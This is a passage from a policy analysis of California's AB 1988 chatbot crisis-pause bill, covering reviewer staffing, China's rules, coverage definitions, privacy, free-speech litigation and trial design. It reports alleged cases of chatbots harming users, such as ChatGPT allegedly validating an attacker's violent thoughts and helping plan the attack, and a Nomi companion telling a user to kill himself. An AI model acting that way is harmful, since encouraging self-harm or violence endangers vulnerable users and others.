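There seems to be no public answer. In *Legislative Update*, a July memo to the board, Helms (2026) reports that staff passed on the feedback. Neither that memo nor the one Helms wrote in June mentions a reply. Pellerin may have answered privately, but she didn't change the text.

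Legislators could have asked about the cost of human review at the bill's first hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), but no member asked a question. Katrina Baker, a volunteer 988 counselor who said she had drafted the bill, testified that its requirements relied on things companies already use, namely contextual detection, rate limiting and session controls. Her list covered only software and left out human review, by far the most expensive part of the bill, which Pellerin had added only two days earlier. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations later estimated costs to the state, but the committee analyses contain no estimate of what reviewers would cost operators.

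The trial of an intervention course for crisis line counselors offers some support for requiring training. But those counselors were talking to callers, whereas AB 1988's moderator may only read the conversation. A moderator mainly needs to distinguish a suicide plan from a song lyric, notice when the chatbot has been making things worse, and know when to involve someone else. A course in crisis conversation would teach only some of these skills.

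Training also can't make up for a bad policy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a case in which a user of the companion app Nomi reported that his AI girlfriend had told him to kill himself. A company representative defended the chatbot, replying that Nomi did not want to "censor" it.

The board's staff suggested that clinical research, hotline data or experience with similar systems might justify the 72-hour window. The clinical research described earlier doesn't, because severe suicidal spells typically last hours. Operators could produce better evidence by measuring how long after a first flag the second usually comes, and what moderators conclude about each. The window also affects staffing, because a shorter one would trigger fewer pauses. If second flags were spread evenly over 72 hours, a 24-hour window would cut the number of pauses by two-thirds. The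 actual reduction would probably be smaller, because many repeats will come within a single conversation.

The time limit is harder to set, because a limit is only useful if the operator has enough reviewers to meet it.

### How many reviewers an operator needs

If an operator pauses 100,000 chats a week and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews require about 16,700 hours of work a week, or roughly 480 reviewers at 35 hours each. The number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to the time per review.

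| Time per pause | Hours of work a week | Reviewers at 35 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 77 seconds | 2,100 | 61 |
| 5 minutes | 8,300 | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 16,700 | 480 |
| 20 minutes | 33,300 | 950 |
| 45 minutes | 75,000 | 2,140 |

The shortest time is the average Koko's moderators took to judge a single post. A review under AB 1988 would take longer, because it covers the context and ends in a written decision. The longest time is a guess at how long a conversation with the user might take. All the figures assume that reviewers spend all their paid time on reviews. If a quarter of that time went on breaks, training and leave, the 480 would become about 640.

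The detector mostly determines whether 100,000 pauses a week is realistic. In the earlier example, a chatbot with a million weekly users would pause about 1,300 of them if false flags rarely repeated for the same person, and about 10,200 if they nearly always did. An operator would therefore need between 10 million and 76 million weekly users to reach 100,000 pauses. California has about 39 million people, so under a law that applied only there, even a very popular chatbot would reach that number only if its detector kept flagging the same people by mistake. At 10 minutes per review, the chatbot with a million users would need 6 reviewers in the first case and 49 in the second, so improving the detector could save more money than speeding up the reviews.

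If a reviewer costs $36 an hour (an assumed figure), each 10-minute review costs $6, and 100,000 reviews a week cost about $31 million a year. A large AI company could afford that. A small operator would pay far more per pause, because keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes 168 staff hours a week, or about five people. With 20 pauses a week, it would have a little over three hours of reviewing to do, but round-the-clock cover would cost more than $300,000 a year, or about $300 per pause.

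Small operators could share a review service, since AB 1988 lets the moderator be an "agent" of the operator. Sharing would cut costs sharply, but another company would then be reading users' most private conversations.

### How the wait grows

A lone reviewer can complete six 10-minute reviews an hour, but a queue forms well before the sixth, because pauses don't arrive at neat intervals. If pauses arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

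wait = 10 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With three pauses an hour, *u* is one-half and the average wait is 10 minutes. The average wait rises to 20 minutes with four pauses an hour, 50 minutes with five, and almost two hours with five and a half. At six or more, the queue never stops growing.

Large teams handle irregular arrivals much better than small ones, because whichever reviewer finishes first takes the next chat. On the same assumptions, 480 reviewers spread evenly over the week would keep the average wait to about 11 minutes, even though they would be busy 99% of the time. But they would have almost no spare capacity, and when pauses arrive faster than a team can review them, waits keep growing however large the team is. The next table shows how long a newly paused user would wait if 100,000 pauses arrived each week and reviewers worked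 through them in order.

| Reviews completed each week | Wait after one week | Wait after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 9 hours | 35 hours |
| 90,000 | 19 hours | 3 days |
| 80,000 | 42 hours | 7 days |

In practice the growth would slow a little, because a user who is already paused can't trigger another pause. It could also start suddenly. If a faulty update doubled the detector's flags for one day, a team with 10% spare capacity would need about ten days to clear the extra chats, and a team with none would never catch up.

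Shift patterns matter as much as headcount. Suppose pauses arrive evenly through the day and the operator hires exactly enough people to review them all, but everyone works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., seven days a week. When reviewers start each morning, the chats paused over the previous 16 hours are waiting. A user whose chat paused at 3 a.m. is behind everyone from the ten hours before that, and gets a review at about 12:20 p.m., more than nine hours after the pause. The same number of people working around the clock could have reached that user within minutes. A law that set a ratio of reviewers to users but ignored reviewers' hours would allow this delay.

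Reviewers could also take the most alarming chats first. This is clearly right for people in danger, but an overloaded team might never get to the least alarming chats. Those would mostly belong to people flagged by mistake, such as the novelist, who would lose the chatbot indefinitely under a rule that ends the pause only after a review.

### What a time limit should require

California legislators were considering a time limit for reaching a human in customer service, where the stakes are much lower. AB 1609, which the Assembly Committee on Health describes in its analysis of AB 1988, would require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human agent within 15 minutes. The duty would apply only during a ten-hour business day, so a crisis rule copied from it would not cover conversations in the middle of the night.

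A company could easily meet a limit on the average wait while leaving some people waiting all night. A better rule would require, say, 95% of reviews to finish within 30 minutes in every part of the day, including overnight. The exact numbers would be a judgment, since no research shows how fast a review must be to help. Even 30 minutes would be too slow for people who act within minutes of deciding, and for them the 988 links on the screen would matter more than the moderator.

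The law also needs to provide for missed review deadlines. Keeping the chatbot paused penalizes the user for the operator's understaffing, while restoring it unchanged gives the operator a reason to miss the deadline. Restoring it in a restricted form, with the review still due and the delay counted in the operator's annual report, limits both problems.

Any deadline will tempt reviewers to rush. A moderator with 40 chats waiting can clear most of them by approving each at a glance, which would make the operator's figures look excellent. A regulator could check for this by having clinicians reread a random sample of decisions.

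### China's human takeover rule

China came close to requiring much more than a review. Its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates them in full. A provider that identified a high-risk tendency would have had to send a prepared message with comfort, encouragement to seek help, and options for professional assistance. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human operator would have had to take over the conversation, and the provider would have had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

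Takeover would have avoided the main weakness of AB 1988's pause, which may leave the user without a reply, but it would have been far more expensive. If each conversation took 45 minutes, handling 100,000 a week would require more than four times as many staff as reviewing the same number for 10 minutes each, and the staff would need the skills of crisis counselors. Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the requirement "striking and logistically complicated" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*.

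They also report the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a user who thinks a sensitive conversation is private may be alarmed when another person suddenly appears in it, which could make the crisis worse. The objection is convincing for users who confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. It is weaker if the operator first asks whether the user would like to talk to a person. AB 1988 avoids the sudden appearance, since its warning mentions human review and the moderator can stay out of sight, but a stranger still reads the conversation.

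Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they came into force on 15 July. The final version appears to drop the takeover duty. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's article-by-article summary, providers must intervene when they detect a threat to life, such as an intent to commit suicide, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The summary doesn't mention takeover. Under the draft, providers' safety assessments also had to cover their "human takeover measures", but the summary of the final version refers only to emergency response.

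Latham & Watkins' summary may leave things out, so anyone relying on this difference should check the Chinese text of the emergency provisions. The summary gives no reason for the difference. Cost or Daum's objection could explain it, but either would be a guess. A provider could presumably still choose takeover as its way of intervening.

The final measures do address two things AB 1988 leaves open. Providers must have content management staff in proportion to the type, scale and users of their service. This standard is vague, but it makes understaffing a violation. Providers must also have users supply an emergency contact in the service agreement, so that the provider has someone to call. The draft had required this only of minors and elderly users.

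A violation that endangers life and has harmful consequences can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), far less than the cost of keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock in the California example. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which probably matters more than the fine. The measures have been in force for less than five months, and no data seem to be available yet on how often providers contact someone or what happens next.

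### What the moderator can do after reading the chat

**Resuming the chat** is the right outcome for most mistaken flags, and resuming quickly limits the damage they do. It can also be right for a suicidal user if the chatbot has been steering them toward help. The moderator should also be able to resume the chat with restrictions, because cautious moderators would lean toward closing the account if the only alternative were resuming without restrictions.

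Suspending or closing the account protects the operator more reliably than it protects anyone else. At Tumbler Ridge, for example, the attacker had a second account despite OpenAI's ban. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI's systems had flagged her posts about gun violence, but the company did not alert the Canadian police. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent thoughts and helped her plan the attack.

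AB 1988 would not necessarily have changed any of this. It leaves the outcome to the operator's policy, so a moderator could have reviewed the chat, closed the account and told nobody while still complying fully. A report might not have prevented the attack either, since eight months passed between the ban and the killings, and police can't keep watch on everyone who writes about guns. But by banning her, OpenAI lost its best way of seeing what she wrote next, and it gave nobody else the chance to investigate.

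A second account also resets AB 1988's count, unless the operator can tell that both belong to one person. The bill doesn't state whether the 72 hours apply to a user or to an account. Operators could link accounts by phone number, payment details or device, but this would mean tracking people more closely, including the many with a second account for innocent reasons. Keeping a suicidal user's account open with restrictions is usually safer, because the 988 links and any named contact stay attached to it.

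**Telling a contact** can bring help from someone who knows the user, but the operator needs a name and number, which AB 1988 doesn't require it to collect. China's approach solves that problem by gathering sensitive information from everyone in case a few need it. An adult's emergency contact may also be the partner they are afraid of, so moderators need the same discretion for adults that Adam's Law allows for children.

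Calling the police is most justified when someone is about to act and nobody else can reach them. The privacy committee lists the case of a 26-year-old in Florida who allegedly told ChatGPT that his preparations for suicide were complete. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died. A welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, might have been the only way to get someone to him in time.

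The same visit can do serious harm. Armed officers may frighten someone who is already desperate, and they may use force or the person may end up in hospital unwillingly. The user may also never confide in anyone again, and fear of the police put off many of the reluctant users in the Koko trial. No study appears to have followed people whom police visited after a chatbot operator's report, so nobody knows whether such visits save more lives than they endanger.

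Crisis lines also sometimes send help to callers who don't want it, but their counselors have talked to the caller first and usually tried to agree on an alternative. A moderator who has only read a transcript knows much less and may not know where the user is. Before calling the police, the moderator should normally offer the user a live transfer to 988, unless the delay would be dangerous.

Even a low error rate would send police to many people who don't need them. If only 20% of 100,000 weekly pauses were correct, as in one of the earlier scenarios, 80,000 would be mistakes. If moderators wrongly called the police in 1% of those cases, they would cause 800 needless visits a week. An operator could reduce that number by requiring a second, clinically trained reviewer to approve each police call and limiting calls to threats that are both specific and imminent. Because a second review takes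 time, the operator would need that clinician on duty overnight as well.

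## Deciding which chatbots are covered and fitting the rule to other law

Which chatbots the law covers partly determines how many chats moderators must review and what share of them are paused by mistake. AB 1988 borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is based on what a system can do. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Broadband & Video Association, which represents the cable industry, called that definition too broad and asked for one like New York's, which is based on what a system was designed to do.

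### California's definition and New York's

The key phrase in California's definition is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot must have all three features to be covered.

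The table applies both definitions to four products. These are readings of the text, not court rulings.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Probably covered, because it can remember users and talk about their feelings | Arguable, because OpenAI could call it mainly a research and productivity tool |
| Replika | Covered | Covered |
| Customer-service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that |
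| Game character | Excluded if it can discuss only the game, and not topics such as mental health | No game exclusion, but covered only if designed for a relationship and has all three features |

The most important question is whether the definitions cover ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, and the committee both expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. New York's definition might cover ChatGPT, since OpenAI's chief executive has said it can "act like a friend", but a court would probably have to decide. Six of the ten suicides on the committee's list involved ChatGPT, so New York's definition could have exempted the product linked to most of the deaths behind the bill.

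The association's wording differs slightly from New York's in covering software "designed, marketed, or optimized" to simulate a relationship, so an operator's advertising could help bring its chatbot under the law. It keeps New York's three required features, but the one about unprompted questions is poorly suited to a crisis law. An operator could escape the law by removing those questions, even if its chatbot still discussed suicide for hours. Having the chatbot check on a distressed user the next morning could help bring it under the law, because that check is an unprompted question.

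California's broad definition takes in general assistants, where crises are rarer than on mental health apps, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong. In July 2025, CCIA (2025) warned that SB 243 could also cover tools for tutoring, mock interviews and customer service. AB 1988 excludes bots used only for customer service but doesn't mention tutoring. A patient tutoring bot that remembers a lonely student might meet a social need and so be covered.

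The two California measures also differ in which operators they cover. The committee reads SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer multiple chatbots, while AB 1988 would apply to anyone who offers one. On that reading, a company with a single chatbot would have to pause it in a crisis but would have no duty under SB 243 to refer users to help. The committee suggested that Pellerin consider integrating her bill with existing law, which could close this gap.

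A drafter could use California's definition for referrals, which do little harm when mistaken, and a narrower one for pauses. The narrower definition could cover chatbots that are marketed as companions or that many people use as companions.

### Adults or only minors

Six of the ten users on the committee's list who died by suicide were adults, so a pause limited to minors could have applied to only four. The list isn't a representative sample, but it suggests that adults need protection too. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument for its *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law it wrote with two other advocacy groups. The bill would cover all chatbots and users of all ages.

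The case for limiting a pause to minors is mostly legal and practical. States have more power to restrict what children do, and a child usually has a parent the operator could contact. There is no evidence that a pause works better for minors than for adults.

A rule for minors also requires operators to know which users are minors. Eichen and Leong explain that most apps will be able to rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots used in a browser, California's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not the user's own statement of their age. Some adults would therefore have to give up privacy to show that the rule doesn't apply to them.

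Without a trial, a reasonable compromise would be to require referrals for everyone and an immediate stop when the chatbot's own replies become harmful. A locked pause with human review could apply to minors by default and to adults who chose it in advance. Many adults who needed the pause would never choose it, which is a serious weakness, but this compromise would avoid forcing an untested lockout on millions of people.

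### What Adam's Law requires in a crisis

Under Adam's Law (SB 1119), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. The enacted text, reprinted by GovBuddy, also requires the operator to tell the child when it is notifying a parent, and to have a documented crisis protocol with "timely in-service support" and a clear referral to a crisis service.

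| | Adam's Law | AB 1988, April version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strongest duty | Credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Second credible crisis expression in 72 hours, including threats to others |
| Required response | Parent notice or direct crisis line connection | Chatbot stops until a human moderator has reviewed the chat |
| Records | Relevant conversations kept for at least three years in some cases | Detections, pauses and actions, with no set retention period |
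| Private lawsuits | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | Anyone injured, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation |

Adam's Law didn't adopt the pause. It has no forced stop triggered by a crisis, no 72-hour count and no human moderator. Its direct connection to 988 resembles the links in AB 1988, but that idea wasn't unique to Pellerin's bill. The nearest thing to a pause is a provision on memory for users aged 16 and 17. An operator that turns memory on by default for them must prevent its safety measures from weakening, using controls that may include "limits on multiturn conversations". Such a limit could end a long conversation whether or not the user was in crisis.

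Legislators weakened the parent notice before passing the law. The June version would have required notice within 12 hours when a linked child faced a substantial risk of harm, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version requires notice "as soon as practicable", and only if the operator chooses parent notice over the crisis line connection.

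It also gives operators a reason to choose the connection. An operator that sends a parent notice must preserve, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. An operator that only offers the connection doesn't have this duty unless it later learns that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator also can't delete the child's account while it is linked to a preserved record. If legislators revived AB 1988, they would have to reconcile this restriction with the moderator's option to cancel an account.

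### Privacy and the duty to detect

An operator can't detect a crisis without analyzing private conversations and drawing a conclusion about the user's mental health. According to Hanson, that conclusion counts as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy law, which heavily restrict its use. Both states have also passed chatbot laws that will require operators to look for suicidal thoughts from 2027, so operators will have to make inferences whose use the privacy laws restrict.

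Asking users for consent at sign-up would only partly solve this. Hanson notes that privacy laws such as Vermont's H 814 require consent that people can revoke. If a user in crisis withdrew consent, the operator might have to choose between respecting that decision and continuing to screen their messages. Hanson also worries that detectors could be trained on too few examples from the people they most need to recognize.

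A legislature could resolve the conflict by permitting detection for safety and prohibiting other uses of the results. Adam's Law partly does this for children. It lets operators use a child's personal information to protect user safety, and its restriction on memory doesn't apply to information needed to keep the child safe. So on Wednesday, an operator could consult a note about Monday's messages. AB 1988 has no equivalent provision, even though its 72-hour count depends on remembering an earlier crisis expression.

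Human review is more intrusive because an employee or contractor reads what the user wrote. OpenAI already tells users that its staff may review flagged content, but AB 1988 would require a review after every pause, including mistaken ones. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million weekly users, reviewers would read chats from up to about 9,000 people a week who weren't in crisis.

CCIA objected to AB 1988's human review and reporting requirements partly on privacy grounds. The bill keeps identifying information out of the annual reports, which answers part of that objection. But it doesn't limit how much of a conversation the moderator may read or how long the operator may keep it, or prevent the operator from using information from the review for advertising or training. A drafter could easily add those limits.

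Deleting chats quickly would be a mistake, though, because families and regulators may need them to find out what a chatbot told someone who later died. The three-year rule in Adam's Law is a reasonable model, as long as it covers only serious cases and the operator restricts who can open the records.

### Whether a pause restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including the right to receive it, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's death. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports.

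The ruling was less final than the law firm's title suggests. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. The family settled in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to provide a final answer.

FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the company's argument that courts have repeatedly dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led to a suicide. The company also argued that an order changing its chatbots would violate users' right to interact with them, an argument that applies directly to a pause.

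The First Amendment issue has come up again in a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow argues that the amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot statute violates the First Amendment. The closest parallel to a forced pause is a Virginia law that set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16. A federal judge blocked it on 27 February 2026, finding that the trade association NetChoice would probably win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The ruling is preliminary, but it is also a bad sign for the time limits in Adam's Law.

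According to the judge's opinion, *Virginia PI Opinion Granted* (2026), the state defended the limit as a reasonable rule about the time, place and manner of speech. California would find it harder to defend AB 1988 this way, because such rules generally have to be neutral about content and what the user says triggers AB 1988's pause. A court might therefore require California to prove that the pause serves a vital purpose and that nothing less restrictive would work. Preventing suicide is clearly vital, but SB 243 already requires a referral, and California has no trial showing that a pause adds anything to it. A detector that was wrong about most of the people it flagged would further weaken California's case.

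Supporters can reply that a pause regulates how a product behaves in an emergency, does not ban any opinion, and leaves the user free to talk to anyone else. If other courts share Conway's doubts, operators may also struggle to claim the chatbot's replies as their own speech. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't remove the user's right to receive the replies. They would also be more convincing for a pause of a few minutes than for one that lasts until a moderator is free.

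Rulings on other child-safety laws are mixed:

- **Ohio:** In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the state's position on a law restricting minors' use of social media, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticize.
- **Nebraska:** That same month, a judge blocked age verification and parental consent rules but left in place a duty to give parents a monitoring dashboard, MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports.
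- **California:** In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, narrowed an order blocking its design rules for children's online services. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) notes that a lower court had blocked the whole law.

Mandated wording raises a separate problem because it makes a company convey the state's message. In November 2025, a judge blocked Colorado's law requiring social media warnings for young people while the case continued (Beecher Local, *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit*, 2025). NetChoice sued over New York's warning labels on 13 November 2026 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

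Courts usually give states more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts than to make them express contested opinions. The 988 contact details should therefore be the easiest part of AB 1988's messages to defend. The statement that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and reduce emotional intensity is harder to defend, because it makes the operator present the state's untested theory to the user. It is also jargon, so drafters could drop it with little loss.

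### What lawsuits would encourage operators to do

The right to sue gives operators a strong financial incentive to pause users. In the earlier staffing example, a review cost about $6, while AB 1988's minimum damages are $1,000 per violation. Ignoring legal fees and lost business, it would be cheaper to pause a user whenever the chance of having to pay $1,000 for not pausing was above 0.6%. An operator worried about lawsuits would therefore treat even an ambiguous remark as a second crisis expression.

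An operator would also benefit from having fewer detections on record, because two detections without a pause would be strong evidence of a violation. Such records can support much larger claims, such as the Raine family's, which relies on the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An operator could make that argument more easily if it had few records of what its system had detected.

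An operator could make its detector less sensitive and so have less to record, without destroying any evidence. CCIA's complaint that vague standards would invite costly litigation is fair, and such standards would also make it hard to punish operators for weakening their detectors.

Adam's Law reduces the risk of lawsuits over technicalities because it does not guarantee plaintiffs at least $1,000 in damages and requires serious emotional distress for emotional harm claims. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Hanson reports that most states leave enforcement of their chatbot laws to the attorney general, while California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also allow private suits.

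A better version of AB 1988 would protect an operator from the $1,000 minimum only if the operator met a published detection standard, kept complete records and reviewed pauses on time. Careful record-keeping would then help an operator in court, and a family could still sue for the actual harm a chatbot caused.

### Federal law

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, so the order also called for proposed legislation to preempt state laws, with an exception for child safety.

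Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the main federal chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require operators to verify users' ages. The ban goes much further than a pause would for minors, but the bill would not require pauses for adults.

California passed Adam's Law in September 2026, with a clause stating that it doesn't require operators to violate federal law. A drafter should check whether Congress has acted since the end of 2025. If a federal law followed the executive order's approach, a pause for minors would probably survive as a child-safety measure, but the same pause for adults might not.

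## Testing whether a pause reduces harm

If a court required California to prove that a pause prevents harm, the state would need evidence that nobody has yet collected. There appears to be no trial of a crisis interruption pause, nor any registered plan for one. The systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies that follow users in real-world settings and measure how chatbots' responses affect them. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a review of how crisis lines use AI, not a trial of a pause.

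### The closest study so far

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested human follow-up in Sona, a mental health chatbot, but never paused the chatbot. They recruited adults online in two phases. Clinicians tried to contact anyone who reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or, in the second phase, while talking to the chatbot.

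On average, clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert. They reached 31% of the people who triggered alerts in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they also sent text messages. So clinicians can respond quickly, but they often fail to reach the person.

Across both phases, 214 people reported suicidal thoughts at the start. A month later, 130 of them answered the questionnaire again, and 67 of those no longer reported any. Suicidal thoughts come and go, and the study had no comparison group, so the same number might have improved without a call. Nobody knows how the 84 who didn't answer were doing.

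Randomized trials of chatbots are practical. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot were less distressed a week later than people who had only completed assessments. But people who have just told a chatbot they want to die are much harder to study than volunteers upset about a breakup.

Operators could run far larger studies, but most of what they have published rates their models' replies and doesn't measure what users did next. The ratings also depend on judgments that experts can disagree on. Platformer reports that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

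### Four responses to compare

A useful trial would randomly assign flagged users to one of four groups.

| Group | What a flagged user gets |
|---|---|
| Usual response | Whatever the chatbot does now, including the crisis referral |
| Improved referral | Large 988 links and short answers to common fears about seeking help, while the chat continues |
| Short pause | The same improved referral, but no replies for 20 minutes |
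| Pause until review | The same improved referral, but no replies until a moderator has made a decision |

The most important comparison is between the improved referral and the short pause, because they differ only in whether the chatbot stops. If researchers compared only the first and last groups, supporters could credit the pause with a benefit that came from a better-designed 988 button. The last two groups differ in both pause length and human review. A fifth group, in which a moderator reviewed the chat while it continued, would help separate those two effects.

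The "usual response" that a pause would be compared with varies by product. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 scripted conversations each, in which a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then kept declining help. Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. But some chatbots stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals than others, and these more often presented themselves as the user's support. A pause might appear to help when compared with one of these chatbots but not with a more persistent one, so a trial on one product wouldn't show whether pauses help on all of them.

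Researchers also have to choose when to randomize users. AB 1988's warning is part of the intervention because it may lead users to hide a second crisis expression. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomize users when their first crisis expression is flagged and include all of them in the analysis, even those who never trigger a pause. Randomizing at the second flag would need fewer participants but would leave out users who hid a second crisis expression because of the warning.

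### What to measure

The table ranks the outcomes from easiest to hardest to study. The order of importance is roughly the reverse.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with human help | Whether a pause leads more people to call, text or chat with someone | Whether the contact made them safer |
| Distress an hour later | Whether people calm down sooner than they would have anyway | Whether they are less likely to act |
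| Return to the chatbot, or a move to another | Whether the pause drives people away, and where they go | Whether leaving was good for them |
| Self-harm, including suicide attempts | Whether the pause prevents serious harm | Effects on deaths, or small effects in a modest trial |
| Death by suicide | Whether the pause saves lives | Anything useful, unless the trial is enormous |

Clicks on a 988 link are the simplest measure of contact with the crisis line, but a pause could increase them only because it leaves the user with nothing else to press. Completed calls or text conversations would be better evidence. The chatbot's operator would have to get records of them from the crisis line, with the user's permission, or ask the user the next day.

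An operator can see when a user returns to its own chatbot, but it has to ask to find out whether the user moved to a competitor's. Neither a return nor a move is easy to interpret. In the first phase of the Sona study, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached talked to the chatbot again. Glasner and colleagues warn that continued use doesn't establish that a person is safe.

Missing answers could badly distort the results. In the Koko trial, 59% of flagged users never answered the follow-up. If a pause made people angry and the angriest ignored the survey, the pause group would look calmer than it was. Researchers should report response rates for each group and recalculate the results using pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't answer.

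For a first trial, the most practical main outcome is contact with human help, followed by distress an hour later. The trial should also track self-harm as a safety measure, though it would be too small to detect a modest change.

### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

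Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the pause did nothing, the trial would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

If a pause raises the share of people who contact human help from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group. The next table repeats the calculation for rarer outcomes. All the rates are illustrative, not estimates for chatbot users. The last column assumes that only 20% of participants are really in crisis and that the outcome never occurs among the rest.

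| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group | If only 20% are in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with human help | 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 6,700 |
| Suicide attempts | 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 | 350,000 |
| Deaths by suicide | 20 to 16 per 100,000 | 1.8 million | 8.8 million |

A poor detector therefore makes a pause harder to evaluate as well as more annoying. Wrongly flagged users dilute any effect, so researchers should either improve the detector first or have clinicians classify the flagged messages without knowing which group each user was in.

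Testing several groups also requires more people. With four groups and three planned comparisons, a common correction for the added risk of a false positive raises the first figure from 1,090 to about 1,450 per group, or 5,800 people in total. If 59% of participants didn't answer the survey, the trial would have to enroll about 14,000.

A trial large enough to measure help-seeking would reveal almost nothing about deaths and little about suicide attempts. With 1,090 people per group and an attempt rate of 0.5%, researchers would expect five or six attempts in each group. Even if a pause raised that rate by half, the difference could easily be due to chance.

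ChatGPT has enough users for much larger trials. A two-group trial measuring suicide attempts would need about a tenth of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Finding out who had attempted suicide would be harder, because most attempts never appear in an operator's logs. Researchers would need surveys, or permission to link accounts to hospital records in many countries.

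### Randomizing people in crisis

Randomly assigning chatbot responses to suicidal people is defensible as long as experts are uncertain which response works best and nobody gets less help than the law requires. In California, this means that every group must receive a crisis referral. Without a trial, operators still choose a response for millions of people without knowing which works best, and they learn little from it.

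The strongest objection to a trial is that pausing the chatbot would cut some people off from help they had chosen. People interviewed and surveyed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) saw turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis as a way of seeking help. Researchers can reduce that risk by starting with short pauses and making sure a counselor is available before the chatbot stops. They should not randomize anyone who describes a specific, imminent plan, because that person needs a human immediately. Excluding these users means the results would not apply to those in the most danger.

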